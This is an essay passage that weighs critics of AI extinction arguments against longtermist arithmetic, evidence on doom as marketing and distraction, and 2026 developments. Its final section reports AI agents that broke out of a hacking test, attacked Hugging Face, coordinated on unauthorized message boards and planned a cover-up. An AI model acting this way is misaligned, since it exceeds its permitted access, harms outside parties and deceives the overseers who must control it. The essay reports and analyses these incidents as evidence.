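The reasoning starts with arithmetic. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that Earth will remain habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for a hundred years, the number of possible future lives is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Now suppose that somebody reduces the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

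10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred times a million. benthams estimates that charities funded by effective altruists save about 50,000 lives a year. At that rate they would need 2,000 years to match a reduction in risk that nobody could ever detect. If the calculation is sound, almost nothing that anyone does for people alive today can compete.

Bender and Hanna mostly make fun of the larger estimate of 10⁵⁸ future lives, which some longtermists reach by including digital people living in simulations across the galaxy. Bender wonders who will do tech support for all those computers. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ doesn't depend on spaceships or simulations, so a critic has to reject one of the argument's premises.

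The most obvious premise to reject is that a life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death. Someone who thinks we should make people happy rather than make more happy people can say that extinction wrongs only those it kills. Crary points out that the opposing view, total utilitarianism, implies that a vast population whose lives are barely tolerable is better than a smaller one whose lives go well, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. benthams replies that longtermists needn't see any good in creating happy people, since they can simply want the far future to go well for whoever lives in it. That is true, but a longtermist who takes this view can't use Bostrom's calculation, because extinction leaves nobody for whom the future could go badly.

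Critics can also doubt that the future will be so long. If humanity faces a 10 percent risk of extinction every century, it will last about ten more centuries on average. At a billion lives per century, that makes 10¹⁰ future lives instead of 10¹⁶, and Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk is worth a hundred lives instead of a hundred million. Oddly, the more dangerous one thinks the whole future is, the less surviving this century is worth. Longtermists such as Ord avoid this by holding that the present is unusually dangerous and that humanity will be much safer if it gets through. They may be right, but they are assuming a lot about the next billion years.

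Gebru recalls an acquaintance telling her, more than ten years ago, that even a minuscule chance of a murderous superintelligence should outweigh everything else because the future holds so many people. Philosophers call this type of argument Pascal's mugging, because a mugger could use it to talk you into handing over your wallet by promising a big enough reward. Brennan says that longtermist philosophers treat such arguments as paradoxes to be solved, and that people who devote their lives to AI risk don't think the risk is one in a billion. But even when a danger is large, any one donor may have only a minute chance of averting it, and nobody can measure a change of 10⁻⁸ in the risk or even tell whether it is a decrease. A safety researcher whose work makes AI easier to sell, for example, might be increasing the risk.

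Finally, one can refuse to add up everyone's welfare from such a detached standpoint. *Eigenism* (2026) objects that strict impartiality between people alive now and people in the year 1,000,000 alienates us from our own present. Crary thinks people who only compare totals can't recognize injustice at all, because doing so often requires knowing its history.

### Suffering now

Bender and Hanna write, in a passage that benthams quotes, that "actually existing human suffering", most of it outside the rich world, "is ignored for hypothetical threats of rogue algorithms". Some longtermists have invited this charge. In a 2019 paper that *Eigenism* quotes, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill say that in evaluating actions we can often start by ignoring the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years: "Short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers." benthams objects that no longtermist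 argues for longtermism by discounting present suffering, since the discounting at most follows from longtermism. He's right about the logic, but present suffering still gets little weight if longtermists evaluate actions this way.

But "ignored" is wrong as a description of effective altruism. The movement began with global poverty and factory farming, as Crary (2023) acknowledges in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She reports that its affiliated groups had come to direct more than $400 million a year, a figure that is several years old and doesn't separate malaria nets from AI research. The estimate of 50,000 lives a year comes from a supporter. But even if it is several times too high, most of those lives are in poor countries, and large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between people alive now and people in the future. Crary objects instead that this charity draws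 money away from movements that would change the economic system behind the poverty. One can agree with her and still admit that it has helped living people, including children who would otherwise have died of malaria.

Bender and Hanna also refuse to "join forces" with AI safety. In a passage quoted in *'The AI Con' should be required reading on AI fears* (Hughey, 2025), they compare it to colour-blind racism, arguing that its mostly white and male researchers claim to protect "everyone" and therefore rank their own concerns above racial and economic justice. Hinton gave them an example when, by Bender's account, he told CNN that his worries were more existential than Gebru's. That was understandably galling. Yet an AI that killed everyone would also kill the poor and the marginalized, who would lose as much as anybody.

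Fear of extinction doesn't need longtermism. About eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation, without counting any future people. The reduction Bostrom considers, a millionth of a percentage point, would save 80. Someone who cares only about the living therefore has good reason to pay for a large reduction in a large risk, but little reason to pay for a minute one. The longtermist premise matters mainly when the probabilities are very small, and most doomers think they are not.

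*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests that longtermism depends on the arguments for AI risk more than those arguments depend on longtermism. Longtermists increasingly defend their view by pointing to existential risks, and many name AI as the leading one this century. If the arguments for AI risk are weak, so is the case for longtermism, and poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. Bender and Hanna would welcome that result, but to reach it they would have to show that the arguments for AI risk fail, rather than discredit longtermism first.

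Bender and Hanna think the doomers' response to climate change undermines their claim to care about humanity's future. In a passage quoted in *The ouroboros of hype* (Walters, 2025), they write that people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" should be building the political will to decarbonize. Instead, they see a "mad dash" towards ever-larger models that use ever more energy.

Brennan answers that longtermism makes climate change more important, because most of its victims haven't been born yet. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at about one in a thousand, and Brennan thinks a longtermist with no bigger worries should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for a ban because they believe AI is more likely to kill everyone. Torres could fairly reply that people can care about future generations and their climate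 without wanting to fill the galaxy with people. In that case, both sides care about the future but disagree about which danger is greater.

The complaint applies to the companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement and went on building data centres, but not to Yudkowsky and Soares. They want a worldwide halt to the race for superintelligence, which would also end the mad dash.

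## Evidence on profit, distraction and danger

Bender and Hanna think talk of extinction is good for business, even though it leads some people to demand a worldwide halt that would cost the AI companies a fortune. Critics took up the question again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI for more than two years, resigned from Anthropic. On X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him up and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

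### Does doom sell?

Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, thinks a warning can be honest and still sell the product. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. But he argues that people who say their work could end humanity also imply that it matters more than anybody else's and deserves enormous investment. Like Russell Johnson, Seymour thinks the fear gives them a reason to keep building, and he notes that it was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind.

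Warnings about AI's dangers might convince customers that it is capable. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, reasons that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails. Yet when Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, looked at more than seventy AI commercials, he found themes that included entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which would also suit ordinary business software. Amazon's joke about a murderous Alexa looks like an exception. Investors are a likelier audience for warnings of doom, because they are buying a share of whatever AI becomes.

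Cal Newport, a computer scientist, finds it bizarre that AI companies warn about their own products. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. Ford would obviously not sell more trucks that way. The comparison is a little unfair to the theory that such warnings are advertising, because catching fire doesn't make a truck more useful, while an AI that could outwit humanity would presumably also be good at the work it was sold to do. Still, most companies with a frightening product try to keep quiet about it.

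*On the sincerity of AI bosses* (Doctorow, 2026) reports that Newport thinks the heads of the AI companies are terrified of what they are making, and that their warnings aren't a marketing ploy. Newport cites a long record of their words and deeds. Doctorow accepts that there are true believers but thinks they share their boardrooms with cynics, who use the scare story to persuade employers that "modestly useful utility software" can replace their workers. In his view, each group exploits the other until their interests diverge. He says this happened when Nvidia's best customers began to demand that everyone stop buying its chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded by pointing out that the chips run ordinary cloud software.

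Doctorow tells this as a joke about hypocrisy, but it is also evidence against the advertising theory. Nvidia profits from AI investment about as directly as any company can. If talk of doom reliably increased that investment, Huang should have welcomed the talk.

The alarm has also worked against AI companies in other ways. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States had strict safety rules. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement that Anthropic's chief executive signed in 2023, organized another statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* lists both safety researchers and accelerationists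 among the signers. The statement came out on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. People secretly promoting Anthropic would not have chosen a day so bad for the company.

However, investors didn't seem to mind. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the shares closed their first day up 17 percent. Seymour could fairly say that the warning didn't hurt the company much, since one of its researchers gave humanity a one in ten chance of dying soon and it then held the largest share sale on record. But the sale doesn't show that the warning helped, because investors had plenty of other reasons to buy shares in a leading AI company.

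Nobody has shown that it helped in earlier years either. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while the risk of extinction from AI was in the news. They think ChatGPT is a better explanation for the growth, because it impressed people, who then both invested more and worried more. This seems right, but it is an argument from plausibility. An effect too small to explain an eightfold rise could also still be worth a lot of money.

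Frightening language may help companies more in court than in advertising. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns investigators against calling the models "rogue" or "misaligned". If the inquiry is about what a model did, managers don't have to explain why they gave it the chance. Companies can benefit from this even if the alarm puts off investors, so it is a better argument than the one about advertising. A similar worry concerns who writes the rules. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the September alarm with an essay that called for a slower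 pace but mostly proposed voluntary measures.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge of distraction directly, though only on the public, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

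Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. The first read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about immediate dangers, the third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated outcomes such as catastrophe, bias and misinformation. In June they rated each outcome on all three of the researchers' measures: whether AI is capable of causing it, how likely it is within ten years, and how much it would matter.

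The doom headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both February and June. But concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In February the doom headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. The rise in June was smaller and could have been chance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. Whichever headlines people read, they thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

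One result from May points the other way, towards distraction. People who had read the doom headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). In the larger June experiment, the ratings were slightly higher instead, which was also consistent with no effect.

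So a person who reads that AI may kill everyone doesn't stop caring about deepfakes. But Bender and Hanna are at least as worried that senators will be distracted. Someone filling in a survey can rate every danger nine out of ten, while senators have limited hours for hearings and a foundation can't give the same grant twice. Reading five headlines in a survey is also much weaker exposure than three years of news coverage and lobbying. To measure the effect on lawmakers, somebody would have to count hearings and bills, and then estimate what Congress would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Research funding raises the same difficulty, since a grant for alignment may come from a donor who would never have paid for work on police software.

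Swoboda and colleagues address this question more directly by splitting the distraction argument into parts. According to that argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate about the future. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They find most of these links unsupported. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Organizations that work on AI ethics kept their funding.

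Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, but anyone can check what Newsom signed. A bigger problem is that the evidence consists of examples rather than a count. The examples refute the claim that politicians have forgotten about present harms, but not the weaker claim that politicians would have done more about those harms without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues admit that the two concerns sometimes compete. For instance, someone worried about bias may want to put effort into cleaning the training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless.

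Bender and Hanna's own podcast offers more recent but mixed evidence. According to the notes for Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), voters in the November elections widely rejected AI boosters and new data centres. This was two months after Coxon's warning, so fear of superintelligence had evidently not kept the public from noticing the data centres being built nearby. But if the podcast's complaint about leading Democrats is accurate, politicians may be distracted even if voters are not, and the survey experiments could not detect that.

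### AI capability since the book

*The AI Con*, published in May 2025, found no solid evidence that AI research was on a path to AGI. Results from late 2026 make that judgement look wrong. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. That month OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science about which problems are hard. Anthropic published its refutation as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

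OpenAI's proof of the smoothing conjecture also exists in a form that a computer can check line by line, and a proof that passes is correct whether or not its author understood it. One can still argue that these systems understand nothing, because Bender's "stochastic parrot" was always partly a claim about meaning, and a theorem doesn't settle what meaning is. But if they can solve problems that defeated specialists for decades, calling them parrots is no longer reassuring.

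Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a machine can check its own answers and try again millions of times. Running a hospital or negotiating a treaty offers no such feedback. So someone could accept all these results and still doubt that AGI is near, but they can no longer reasonably say that there is no solid evidence of progress towards it.

### The break-ins of 2026

The second body of new evidence is about how AI agents behave. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that models being tested on their hacking skills had broken out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers called it the first real case of a loss of control, although the immediate consequences were limited. In late August an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that the attack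 was much bigger than people had thought. Some 1,200 agents had built message boards without permission, used them to coordinate the attack, and planned how to cover it up.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first took the incident for a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anthropic also disclosed four break-ins, Meta disclosed one, and Google later confirmed some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, by Anthropic, says that the company had told its models they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. The models discounted the signs that their surroundings were real and carried on. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

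David Futrelle argues in The Nation that all this refutes the sceptics. He compares the incidents to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one in the kitchen can assume there are more. He is particularly annoyed with progressive critics of AI, whom he expected to amplify the alarm. Many dismissed it as marketing instead, and he says they never clearly explained how an employee who attacks his company as he leaves is advertising it. Leigh Phillips, replying to Seymour in Jacobin, names Bender and Hanna as perhaps the leading proponents of the marketing theory and reminds readers that a wolf does come in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

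Bender and Hanna did not change their minds. In August they devoted a podcast episode, "Rumors of a Singularity Have Been Grossly Exaggerated", to the Hugging Face attack and Sam Altman's claim that the singularity had already begun. In September Bender and colleagues described the doomers as a subculture that believes it is building "a machine god, possibly a malevolent one". They referred readers to an essay on the attack by the critic Eryk Salvaggio, which they said dispels the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment".

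That essay, Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, is part of Salvaggio's longer argument about the "system from nowhere", his term for AI described as if no people were involved. In Cybernetic Forests' *A Critical Vocabulary FOR Artificial Intelligence*, he says people do so much of the work that anyone who leaves them out has to put something else in their place, such as an oracle or an emerging superintelligence. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, applies this idea to the details of the incident. He says the agents were coordinating as OpenAI had instructed, and left messages because they had been told to document their work. He argues that OpenAI had either permitted them to reach Hugging Face or built the guardrails badly. He adds that METR's investigation did not cover how good the safeguards were or how far the security breach went.

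Higgins is right about METR, and his corrections are useful against the wilder commentary, such as claims that the agents founded civilizations. But Phillips reports that people had explicitly told the agents not to go online, so it is hard to believe that OpenAI had permitted the attack. The remaining explanation is bad guardrails, which are what doomers worry about. Bad guardrails would make OpenAI's managers responsible for the attack, but they wouldn't show that the danger was invented to make money. The models could also tend to break rules that keep them from getting a good score.

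Seymour's deeper objection is that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. When researchers say that a model "wants" something, they are describing a regularity in its output, and he accuses doomers of treating that description as a cause that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems whether or not they had goals of their own. The objection matters more for predictions of extinction. Those usually require an AI to pursue an aim persistently, across many situations and against everyone who tries to stop it, and cheating on a test doesn't show that a model would do this.

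The incidents are therefore good evidence that capable agents sometimes break rules, work together and attack real targets that nobody chose for them, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. Futrelle himself says that the agents didn't display superhuman intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", but nobody has a way to measure that distance, and even a takeover need not end in extinction. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI companies, takes a sensible middle position. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) defends Coxon as a witness to what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but rejects the prediction that humanity could be gone by 2030.

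Nathan Robinson, a left-wing magazine publisher whom Phillips quotes, asked how extinction was supposed to happen, and whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory to make a virus. The events at Hugging Face don't answer his question, but they do bear on two of the probabilities in Bengio's estimate. The first is the chance that somebody ends up with a dangerously misaligned AI, which now looks harder to put near zero. The second is the chance that existing defences stop it. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and the public learned the scale of the attack only in late August. People did catch these agents, but not quickly, even though the agents were not especially good at hiding.
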